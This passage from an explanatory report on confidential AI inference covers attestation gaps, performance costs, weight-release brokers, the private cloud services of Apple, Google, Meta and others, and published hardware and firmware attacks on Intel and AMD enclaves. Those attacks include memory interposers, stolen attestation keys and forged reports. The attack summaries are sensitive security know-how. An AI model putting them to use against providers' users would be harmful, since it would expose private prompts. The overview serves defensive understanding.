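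The server also signs a value that both sides derive from their live TLS connection. The signature shows that the connection ends inside the machine the program has just checked, so it serves the same purpose as the last term in the formula. The company has removed remote login from the server and publishes the build instructions for its software so that anyone can recompute the measurements.

The post also lists what is missing, and several of the gaps correspond to parts of the acceptance rule:

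- *Signature chain:* the program doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates.
- *Firmware:* the minimum is the version the company's machines had when it approved the software, which may not be AMD's newest.
- *Measurements:* there is no public log, and the company controls every key that signs its public records. Nobody outside the company has rebuilt the software or audited the design.
- *Location:* nothing in the evidence shows where the machine is or that it belongs to the company.

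Other gaps arise after the check. The server's prompt cache keeps its contents until newer prompts displace them or the machine restarts, and its image cache isn't separated by user. Streamed answers have no padding. The company can also see a user's network address and account credential.

The most telling gap is that attestation still accepts an old version of the server software with two known security flaws, one in the operating system's kernel and one in how the model server loads media files. A new version fixes both, but the old one keeps running while users update their programs. Even an up-to-date program may connect to the old version, because its measurement is still on the approved list. To close the gap, the company has to remove that measurement from the program, and users then have to install the update. On an ordinary server, the company could replace the flawed software without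 involving users. Letting users control which versions they accept makes it harder to change the software secretly, but it also delays urgent fixes.

Few companies publish a list of gaps like sol pbc's. A provider that mentions no gaps may have the same ones, so the list shouldn't count against sol pbc when users compare services.

### What the protection costs

Enclaves slow models down because the hardware encrypts and checks data as it moves. Published measurements of the slowdown vary a lot, mostly because researchers used different hardware and software settings.

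| Hardware and study | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Intel processors with SGX or TDX, one processor per machine (Chrapek and colleagues) | 5% to 11% fewer tokens per second |
| NVIDIA H100 (the same study) | 4% to 8% fewer |
| NVIDIA H100 with TDX, July 2026 (Wang, Waqas and Smith) | 15% to 17% fewer |
| NVIDIA B200 with TDX, well configured, June 2026 (Asad and Grunseid) | 1% to 3% fewer |
| NVIDIA B200 with TDX, unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 30% to 40% fewer |

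Chrapek and colleagues ran versions of Meta's Llama 2 on Intel CPUs, without a GPU. The slowdown under TDX grew to between 12% and 24% when a model used two CPUs, because the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested two models on one GPU in Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower figure. Relative to ordinary operation, the losses are the 15% and 17% in the table. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. The researchers suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines.

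In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested NVIDIA's B200, the most recent hardware in these studies. They traced much of its slowdown in confidential mode to commands rather than calculations. Each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One common program sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Combining the commands and overlapping data transfers with calculation removed nearly all of the slowdown on a single GPU, but training a model on eight GPUs was still 10% to 13% slower. Both researchers work for a company that sells confidential computing and has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and also published the bad results.

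The slowdown may exceed 1% to 3% for an agent, which often sends a long input and receives a short tool call. Short answers had the largest slowdowns in these tests. With answers of 256 tokens, one model's slowdown rose from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The GPUs in that test shared the work on each input and had to exchange encrypted results constantly. Another model, spread over its GPUs in a way that avoided most of this traffic, slowed by only 1.9% at 32,000 tokens. A provider of agents therefore has to test with agent traffic, because a benchmark based on long chat answers will probably understate the slowdown.

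These overheads are small compared with those of the main alternative, homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it and needs no enclave. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times.

### Releasing weights to a customer's machine

Attestation also enables the key release that Microsoft recommends for proprietary models on customers' hardware. A hospital, for example, could run such a model on its own servers without being able to copy the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this can work. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that runs in an enclave. The customer's server starts the model software in a confidential virtual machine and sends the broker an attestation report. If the developer has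 approved that software, the broker releases the key, and the server decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The roles are reversed from the expense example. The broker now acts as the client and applies the same acceptance rule, and the key replaces the hotel bill.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification, puts the conditions in a signed file that identifies the weights. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* demonstrates a broker that releases a key for an approved measurement and refuses when the measurement changes. The test used made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key, so it shows that the decision logic works but not that the hardware protects the weights. As with the lease that Microsoft recommends, the server has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop and erase the key.

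Measurements can be too coarse to tell programs apart. Many companies run their software in containers, several to a virtual machine. Confidential AI found that an attestation report covers only what the virtual machine loaded at launch, before the containers start. Two containers on one machine therefore have identical reports even if they run different programs, and any container could have requested another's key. The company had to add a separate way of identifying each container.

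Approved software can also leak the weights if it includes a function for exporting them, because the customer can use that function after a valid attestation. Key release protects the weights less well against a determined customer than against a remote intruder or an ordinary administrator, because the customer could attack the hardware directly.

### AgenTEE: separate enclaves on one device

An agent on a phone may combine a harness from one company with a model from another and apps from several more. Each company may want to keep its part secret from the others and from the phone's operating system. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the harness, the model and each app into separate Arm realms. Each company checks its own realm by attestation before sending in its weights, instructions or keys. The realms also attest to one another, then communicate through memory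 that the operating system can't read.

The shared memory comes from an earlier system, *CAEC* (2025). Forough and colleagues report that sharing memory took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting each message and passing it through the hypervisor. AMD's SEV-SNP can't share memory this way without new hardware, because it encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key.

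AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the time an agent waited for the model, compared with running the harness and the model as ordinary programs, and less than 2.53% compared with running them in ordinary virtual machines. The researchers used a small development board with a prototype of Arm's design and two models that were tiny by current standards. The larger model had about a billion weights and took almost five minutes to produce a typical answer, with or without the protection. The researchers measured only the link between the harness and the model, so the figures don't cover the added delay for an agent with many apps.

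The design mainly protects the companies' property. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own device, and the screen and keyboard stay under the ordinary operating system. Malware in that system could still read what the user types and what the agent answers, but it could not read the agent's memory or an app's keys inside the realms. That would be safer than keeping them in a folder of plain text files.

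### Chains of agents and tools

In the Berlin example, the assistant passes the claim to the finance department's approval agent, which might use an outside service to convert taxi fares into another currency. Attesting the assistant lets the employee's laptop verify which code the assistant runs. That check doesn't cover the approval agent or the currency service, even though both receive part of the claim.

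The assistant could attest the approval agent, and the approval agent could attest the currency service. The employee would then depend on two more lists of approved measurements, which other people wrote and which may be out of date. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem. Current methods let one party check one enclave, but no complete method combines these checks along a chain while also tracking who delegated what and whether anyone has since withdrawn permission.

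Partial solutions exist. Omega, a research system built on AMD's and NVIDIA's enclaves, treats every agent, model and tool as untrusted until it has measured them. Its agents attach a fingerprint of their full configuration to messages they send one another, and rules inside the enclave determine whether a tool call may go ahead. AttestMCP extends the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, with signed statements of what a tool may do. BlockA2A records agents' actions in a shared log that several organisations can inspect.

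None of these can prove that a request kept its meaning as it passed between agents. The employee asked for one hotel bill to be repaid, but the limit to one bill exists only as ordinary text. Any agent in the chain could misread or drop it while running exactly the approved code.

Attestation can also miss old data. A host might restart the approval agent from a copy saved a day earlier. The code and its measurement would be unchanged, so a new report would pass every check. But the agent would not remember the claims it had approved since the copy was saved, and might pay the Berlin claim twice. To prevent this, the agent needs a record of its latest state that the host can't roll back, such as a counter that only goes up.

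## Private cloud services built on enclaves

Phones hold a lot of private data, but the models that fit on them are too small for many requests. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run harder requests on its servers without letting its staff read them. Google and Meta built similar services in 2025, and Cohere and OpenAI followed in 2026. On a phone, the software does the necessary checks automatically, so most users never see a measurement or a certificate.

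### Apple's five requirements

PCC first ran only on servers that Apple built around its own chips. Most enclave services put a protected virtual machine on a shared computer, but PCC protects the whole server, called a node. The gateways and load balancers that pass requests to the node are outside the protected area. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical overview, sets five requirements for this design.

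Under *stateless computation*, a node may use a prompt only to answer it and must keep nothing afterwards, even in a log. This protects old conversations from anyone who seeks them later, such as a thief who steals a disk or a court that orders their disclosure. The node deletes each request after answering it and encrypts its disk with a key that changes at every restart, so data left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

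*Enforceable guarantees* means that technology must enforce the promises without relying on components outside the node. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic and logs thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. In PCC, the phone encrypts the prompt to the keys of nodes it has already checked, so the load balancer, which has no key, can't read it. This would also stop thieves who copy traffic where it enters a provider's systems, as Dragos suspects happened in the largest theft it found.

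Staff at an ordinary provider usually have emergency access to its servers, and ransomware gangs try to steal the passwords for it. The requirement of *no privileged runtime access* removes this access. Nodes have no remote login or debugging tools, nobody can load extra software onto a running node, and log entries can leave a node only if their type was approved in advance.

*Non-targetability* protects a particular person from an attacker who has taken over a few nodes. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which sees the user's network address but can't read the request, and Apple's servers receive the request without the address. The phone uses a blind signature to prove that it may use the service. Apple issues this signature but can't recognise it later. The load balancer then picks a few nodes for the request without knowing who sent it. An attacker who wanted one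 journalist's prompts would have to compromise much of the system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

Unlike NVIDIA, Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a node. To make this harder, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre.

*Verifiable transparency* prevents secret changes to the software. Apple records the measurement of every release in a public log, and phones reject any node whose software isn't listed. Apple also publishes the programs themselves, but this can take up to 90 days after a release is logged, so outsiders may know that a version exists before they can examine it.

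### What outsiders found in Apple's system

In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that runs PCC's server software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced rewards for finding serious flaws and the release of some source code, including the program on the user's device that checks the servers.

That program's published source code doesn't prove what runs on a phone, because Apple's builds aren't reproducible. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse-engineered the installed programs. They confirmed that Macs and iPhones follow the PCC protocol but found several departures from Apple's documentation.

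The departures concern the tokens a device uses to show it is entitled to the service. Each device has a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of one-time tokens. The researchers could use the same one-time token for two to five requests. Apple's servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code, so someone who had only read the code would have believed the check was active. Both faults weaken Apple's defences against abuse of the service more than they weaken users' privacy.

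Another finding does affect privacy. Each one-time token comes with a value that can link it to the device's long-lived token, so anyone with both tokens and the value could work out which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces the risk by sending all three only to the node that handles the request, but an attacker who controlled that node could use them.

Dittmar and colleagues also sent PCC thousands of test questions between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that the answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise of stateless computation, but it is weak evidence, because a node that secretly stored prompts and never used them would give the same answers.

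A researcher found a more serious flaw in the program that sets up a node as it starts. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who supplied the node's configuration could write files with full system privileges and send the node's operating data, including data about inference, to an outside server. In the published source code, the function meant to check part of this configuration was empty. The flaw would probably have been most useful to a malicious insider, a type of attacker PCC is meant to stop. The researcher, who received $150,000, found it in Apple's research environment, which shows that outsiders can find real flaws there.

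The accounting firm EY examined Apple's procedures for approving new nodes, and its *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit didn't cover the integrity of the AI service or the physical security of buildings that Apple rents from three other companies. EY tested whether Apple's controls worked as intended, which is different from searching the code for flaws like the one Sentry reported.

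PCC's privacy came with a weaker model. When Dittmar and colleagues ran a general-knowledge test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7% to 22.8% higher than the PCC model.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple announced new models, built with the technology behind Gemini, that power the new version of Siri. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, including tool use by agents, run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres.

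Apple no longer owns the whole machine there, so it uses Intel TDX to protect the virtual machine and NVIDIA's confidential mode to protect the GPU. It adds several measures because it doesn't want to rely on these alone:

- The software that Google runs outside the virtual machine must also meet the rules on inspection and staff access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say the two companies developed an open-source version of it for PCC. A host that wanted to spy through a side channel would find it harder to run its own measuring program unnoticed.
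- A permanent ledger lists every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder for someone with a genuine chip in a private laboratory to join.
- For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors. Forging it should therefore require breaking the security of both.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys, away from the software that reads incoming requests.

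Apple controls which software runs, and its devices reject any software it hasn't approved. It promised to publish all the software and to give researchers access to live nodes through its bug bounty program.

Apple also said the system would phase in its full set of protections over a summer preview period. The announcement doesn't list the ones missing at the start, so it's hard to tell which protections applied to early users' requests. A developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, how anyone could tell where PCC had processed a particular request, and whether the original guarantees held on every vendor's hardware.

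ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a large update to Apple's PCC security guide on July 7. None of the new chapter titles it lists mentions Google's hardware, but they do show that PCC now runs more than the model. A component called PCC Agent carries out workflows and coordinates tool calls across nodes. Another handles longer conversations and keeps a limited amount of data between requests.

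In 2024, Apple promised that its Private Cloud Compute nodes would keep no user data after returning a response. Keeping data from an agent's earlier steps complicates that requirement. An attacker who takes over a node while it holds this data can read more than the latest request. The extra risk depends on how much data the node keeps and for how long.

It is also unclear how the new Siri divides its work between the phone and the cloud. On the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the details of the extension "a bit vague" but thought the extension was probably enough to keep Apple and Google out. A reader replied, without citing sources, that the phone coordinates the work and that neither the local nor the cloud agent can reach the public internet.

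### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. Two examples are Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries of voice recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*).

In Google's Private AI Compute, a request first reaches servers in AMD enclaves, which pass it to Google's AI chips (TPUs). The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists protections similar to Apple's, including third-party relays, anonymous tokens and no remote login on the TPU machines.

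Apple's and Google's services differ mainly in who checks the servers. An Apple device checks a PCC node's attestation itself. A Pixel phone encrypts its request to a public key that Google has built into the phone's software. Google's key store uses the matching private key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime checks the attestation, so the phone relies on Google to check Google's servers.

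*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review for Google by the security company NCC Group, describes this arrangement. The reviewers conclude that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a company. Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied every prompt. The reviewers consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip could also build in a leak.

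The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. Its most notable finding was a timing leak in the relay that might identify a user under certain conditions. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the signal. That is plausible for a busy service, but the protection depends on how many people are using it at the time.

At launch, Google published only the fingerprints of its server programs, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but couldn't examine it. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and said this would reduce the risk of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

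### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but if an ordinary cloud model summarised those messages, its operator could read them too. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that summarises messages and offers writing suggestions in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Requests reach the service through a relay that hides the user's IP address.

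Meta commissioned two audits of WhatsApp's private inference system. They found 49 issues in total, according to heise's *Writing Help*. NCC Group found 21 of them. Its audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. The security company Trail of Bits found the other 28. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that eight high-severity findings could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

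Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) shows how easily a company can get attestation wrong. One high-severity finding was that nothing guaranteed an attestation was fresh, which the random number in the attestation exchange is meant to ensure. Two medium-severity findings concerned changes of encryption keys that could reveal who a user was. A service that gives one person a unique key can recognise that person's requests despite the relay.

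Meta fixed most of the 28 issues before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. The auditors examined different parts of Meta's and Google's systems, so the high count doesn't show that Meta's service is less safe. The findings suggest that a similar service without an outside audit may still contain such mistakes.

Meta promised to publish parts of its Private Processing system and to extend its bug bounty program to cover it. Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, notes that attestation makes the system verifiable only in combination with other mechanisms and processes.

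### Services for businesses

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, which runs its models on a separate installation for each customer. In September 2026, it added a version that uses Intel or AMD enclaves with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

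Kerner notes that it isn't entirely clear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at startup, it can't detect later changes. An Intel service confirms that the machine matches the approved configuration, so a customer with an Intel-based installation depends on Intel for both the chip and the check.

If each company has a separate installation, its prompts never share a cache with another company's. But the service loses non-targetability, because anyone who wants a particular company's prompts knows which installation to attack.

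Cohere plans to publish the source code of its serving software so that independent auditors can check it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that such auditors look for anything the host could change without the change showing up in the attestation. But publishing the code doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw. At Venice, a smaller provider, volunteers missed a weakness in code that all four of their reviews had covered.

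OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers on November 25, 2026. The service uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs, and OpenAI describes its controls as verifiable, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Only the test customers can use the service, so independent researchers have little chance to check it. A companion service handles safety checks without showing staff the content.

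Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles and risks for a system based on trusted virtual machines. The design prevents anyone from using debugging tools to watch the model run. The paper covers inference, not a whole agent, and doesn't offer a product that customers can test. Anthropic announced a different option for businesses in September 2026. 凤凰网 reports that this option, called EFS, stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. This limits who can read stored data but doesn't by itself hide a prompt from the server that runs the model.

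### The services compared

| Service | Who it is meant to shut out | What outsiders can check | Code | Independent reviews | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC on Apple's chips | Apple's staff and data-centre operators | Devices check each node against a public log, and researchers can run the software | All programs, some source | Node approval effective; flaws in tokens and start-up | Model, some workflows and tool calls |
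| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Apple's and Google's staff | The same, plus a list of hardware, as promised in June 2026 | Programs promised; open-source host software | Began after the period EY audited | Model and tool use, but the phone's share is unclear |
| Google Private AI Compute | Individual insiders, but not Google as a whole | Fingerprints of the server programs | No server programs at launch; one open-source library | Timing leak in relay, hard to exploit | Model, for features on the phone |
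| Meta Private Processing | Meta's staff | Attestation, and the parts Meta publishes | Some components promised | 49 issues | Model, for summaries and writing help |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere and the cloud provider | Customers receive attestation reports | Source planned | Cohere expects them once the code is open | Model |

The last column matters most for the Berlin claim. If the employer ran its own expense assistant and used Model Vault for the model, Cohere couldn't read the hotel bill. But the harness would still handle the bill unencrypted on the employer's server or the employee's laptop, along with the login for the finance system. Apple has gone furthest towards putting the harness inside the protected area, but only for its own assistant and tools.

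Other companies can't easily copy Apple's or Google's design. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, criticises both for relying on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem.

### Who users still have to trust

Users of all these services have to trust the maker of the chip that decrypts their prompts. For PCC on Apple's own servers, Apple designs the chip, writes the software and runs the service. When PCC runs on Google's machines, users also have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Mistakes by more companies could then expose data, but Apple's rule about independent roots of trust should make it harder for any one of them to fake an attestation alone.

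Cryptography can't force a server to delete users' prompts, as Dittmar and colleagues point out. Users depend on the server's software to do that, and on someone having examined the software closely enough to notice if it doesn't. They also depend on the program that checks the server, which Apple, Google and Meta each write for their own services. An update that skipped the check would undo the protection on the server.

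*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, adds the companies that run the relays to the list. If a relay operator and the provider shared their records, they could connect requests to network addresses. Only their agreement not to share them prevents this. The relay can't hide a name that appears in the prompt, so an attacker inside the node would see whose hotel bill it was, but couldn't have chosen in advance to receive that employee's claim.

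A government could also order a company to change its software. Neither Apple nor Google should have old prompts to hand over, so the order could only expose future ones. Apple would have to enter the altered version in its public log, and researchers could examine it within 90 days if Apple kept its promise to publish it. Under the design NCC Group reviewed, Google could approve an altered server internally, and users would have no independent way to find out.

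## How enclave protection has failed

An enclave should hide the Berlin claim from the people who run the server. It fails if someone with physical access breaks the hardware, if the software inside the enclave has a flaw, or if the provider bypasses the enclave or sets it up wrongly. Researchers have broken the hardware in laboratories with cheap equipment, and sometimes without touching the machine. But the intruders who got into two enclave-based AI providers in 2026, Phala and NEAR AI, exploited mistakes in software and settings.

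### Four attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, so an enclave's data constantly leaves the chip. The processor encrypts this data on the way out, but on servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone who watches the connection between the processor and memory can't decrypt a value directly but can learn to recognise it.

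Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided this weakness and guarded against altered or outdated data, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. As Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*, Intel gave up these safeguards to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Language models need the extra space because even small ones take up several gigabytes.

Researchers have used this weakness in several attacks since autumn 2025. Each attack needs an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the rest of the server.

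WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes data moving to and from memory. It works on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers built a dictionary of encrypted values and used it to recover the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. Extracting the key took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the machine was "in fully trusted status", so it wasn't out of date or badly configured.

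Battering RAM can tamper with memory as well as read it. Its board behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents on both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. The board costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work.

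The WireTap team then extended its attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the new attack TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this sort of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest chips can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop a board attached to the server from reading the memory's wiring. Besides attaching the board, the attacker must control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

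The most recent of these attacks, DDRop, works because server processors can't tell whether encrypted data is the latest version. The attack uses a board that discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers used this to read the private memory of a virtual machine under Intel TDX. They also overwrote the launch measurement, so a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode, and a provider can choose another.

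| Attack | Memory | Protection affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the power to change it |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys (Intel), a program's signing keys (AMD) |
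| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | On TDX, private memory and a false launch measurement |

Owners of existing servers can't expect an update that ends these attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with new microcode. The WireTap team suggested faster memory as one defence, because cheap listening equipment can't keep up with it. DDRop's board runs at full DDR5 speed, so faster memory alone won't stop every attack of this type.

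### Why a stolen attestation key is so serious

If a thief steals an ordinary secret from an enclave, such as the key to one stored conversation, the damage is limited to whatever that secret protects. An attestation key is used to sign reports that other machines are trustworthy, so whoever steals one can sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no enclave.

A report signed with a stolen key can pass every check in the acceptance rule. The thief fills in the client's random number, a recent firmware version, an approved measurement and the thief's own public key. The employee's laptop then encrypts the hotel bill with that key, so the thief can read it. According to The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers said this lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the user's data.

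The attacker can also use any genuine machine of an accepted type, such as one they bought, instead of the machine that normally handles the victim's requests. Guards at a large data centre can't prevent that. The attacker still has to get clients to connect to the fake server, which is easy for a dishonest provider and harder for an outsider. The chip's maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft, and revocation only protects clients that check the list of revoked certificates.

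TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's attestation, although it didn't break NVIDIA's chips. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen key to forge the Intel report on the main processor, then paired it with a genuine NVIDIA report on a GPU in a different computer. The client couldn't tell that the two reports described separate machines. The researchers passed NVIDIA's check while running two applications without any enclave protection, one of them a front end for a language model.

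Both applications used dstack, open-source software for running programs in Intel enclaves. NEAR AI and Phala also build on dstack, so the demonstration used a setup close to that of commercial AI providers.

### When "out of scope" is a good enough answer

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeats the company's position that its technology does not promise protection against this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel's announcement lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms the researchers' method covers.

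The exclusion covers active tampering with a running machine, which Intel and AMD assume the data centre's operator will prevent. Memory encryption still protects data if a thief removes a memory module and tries to read it elsewhere.

It is reasonable to assume that a large cloud company won't attack its own customers' machines. *Proof of Cloud* argues that the company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument is weaker for an individual technician, who has much less at stake and may need only a few minutes to carry out an attack. It also doesn't apply to a government that can order the company to cooperate.

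The assumption of physical security fails when the enclave is supposed to keep out the person who has the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. A developer who releases encrypted weights to a hospital's server has a similar problem, because the hospital has physical access to the server. And a user who buys inference from a small provider may not know whether its machines are in a guarded data centre or an office cupboard.

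These users mainly need to know where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* establishes this by linking the processor's own report to one from a separate security component certified by the cloud company. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would then also need a matching report from a machine in that company's data centre. The researchers built a working version on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP can't yet support the method because it lacks comparable measurements after a virtual machine launches.

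Another option is to accept only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place. Apple's ledger of Google machines works roughly this way. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started using one or both methods since TEE.fail. Both methods limit who can attempt a physical attack, but neither fixes the memory encryption, and users have to trust whoever vouches for the location.

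### Attacks by a host from a distance

Several attacks in 2026 broke AMD's SEV-SNP without an interposer. These are harder for AMD to dismiss, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect against a host with full control of the server's software.

Two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior works while the server is starting up, by corrupting the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The host can then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine. It can also make a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a harmless one. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested it on a single Zen 5 processor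 and think two older generations may also be vulnerable.

An attacker needs control of only the hypervisor to use Skyfall, which recovers data that the processor leaves behind when a virtual machine fails to start. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to obtain a disk-encryption key, although they had modified the test machine to make the key easier to capture.

AMD lists fixes for both Skyfall and Mior, dated August 12. It planned to send server makers firmware with the Skyfall fix in November and the Mior fix in December. Server owners then have to install the firmware. Clients also need to raise the minimum firmware version they accept, or a server without the fixes will still pass attestation.

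Mior is the latest in a series of attacks on AMD's security processor. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also misled the processor during start-up, gained access to a victim's memory and forged attestation reports. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found that a hypervisor could change how the processor reaches memory and make it write values of the attacker's choice. Mior reports that its flaw is separate from FABRICKED and from the fix for it. Further flaws seem likely, since researchers keep finding different ways to attack the same component.

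Raising the minimum firmware version may not help on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD designed the signing keys so that old firmware couldn't pretend to be new. Each chip has a secret root value, and in simplified form, repeated hashing turns it into a value for each firmware version:

s₂₅₅ = root, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version 10 receives s₁₀, from which it can calculate s₉ and every earlier value, but not s₁₁. An attacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11, so a client that requires version 11 is safe from that attacker.

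This works only if the root value stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from Milan processors using software alone. They relied on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 and on missing write protection for the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings and secrets. With the root value, they could calculate the key for every version and forge a report for any of them. The acceptance rule's check v ≥ v₀ therefore gives no assurance for that chip. AMD acknowledged the method of running code on the security processor and published a security brief about it in May 2026. A cautious client could refuse all Milan processors.

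### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

The November break-in at NEAR AI happened through a flaw in SGLang, a program running inside the enclave. It didn't involve any weakness in the hardware. NEAR AI says the requests the intruder could have watched included those in confidential mode.

Miller traces the break-in to two mistakes. NEAR AI never set the password meant to protect an administrative function in SGLang, its model server. A flaw in the company's own proxy, which passes requests to that server, then let an outsider reach the function. The attacker had access at some point between November 6 and 8.

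The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users from an internal system, and two customers' API keys appeared in logs. The 18 agents whose data the intruder retrieved were running outside the enclave. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder opened stored conversations from its chat service.

Attestation couldn't have warned users, because NEAR AI's server had started with the approved code, which contained the flaw. Even a client that checked the server during the break-in would probably have accepted it, since the main measurement is taken at launch.

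On a confidential AI server, the trusted computing base includes an operating system, GPU drivers, a proxy and a model server that changes often. A flaw in any of them can expose the data. If the provider also moves an agent's harness into the enclave, the trusted computing base also includes the code for reading mail, opening documents and calling tools. This hides more of the agent's data from the host but gives an outside attacker more code to search for flaws.

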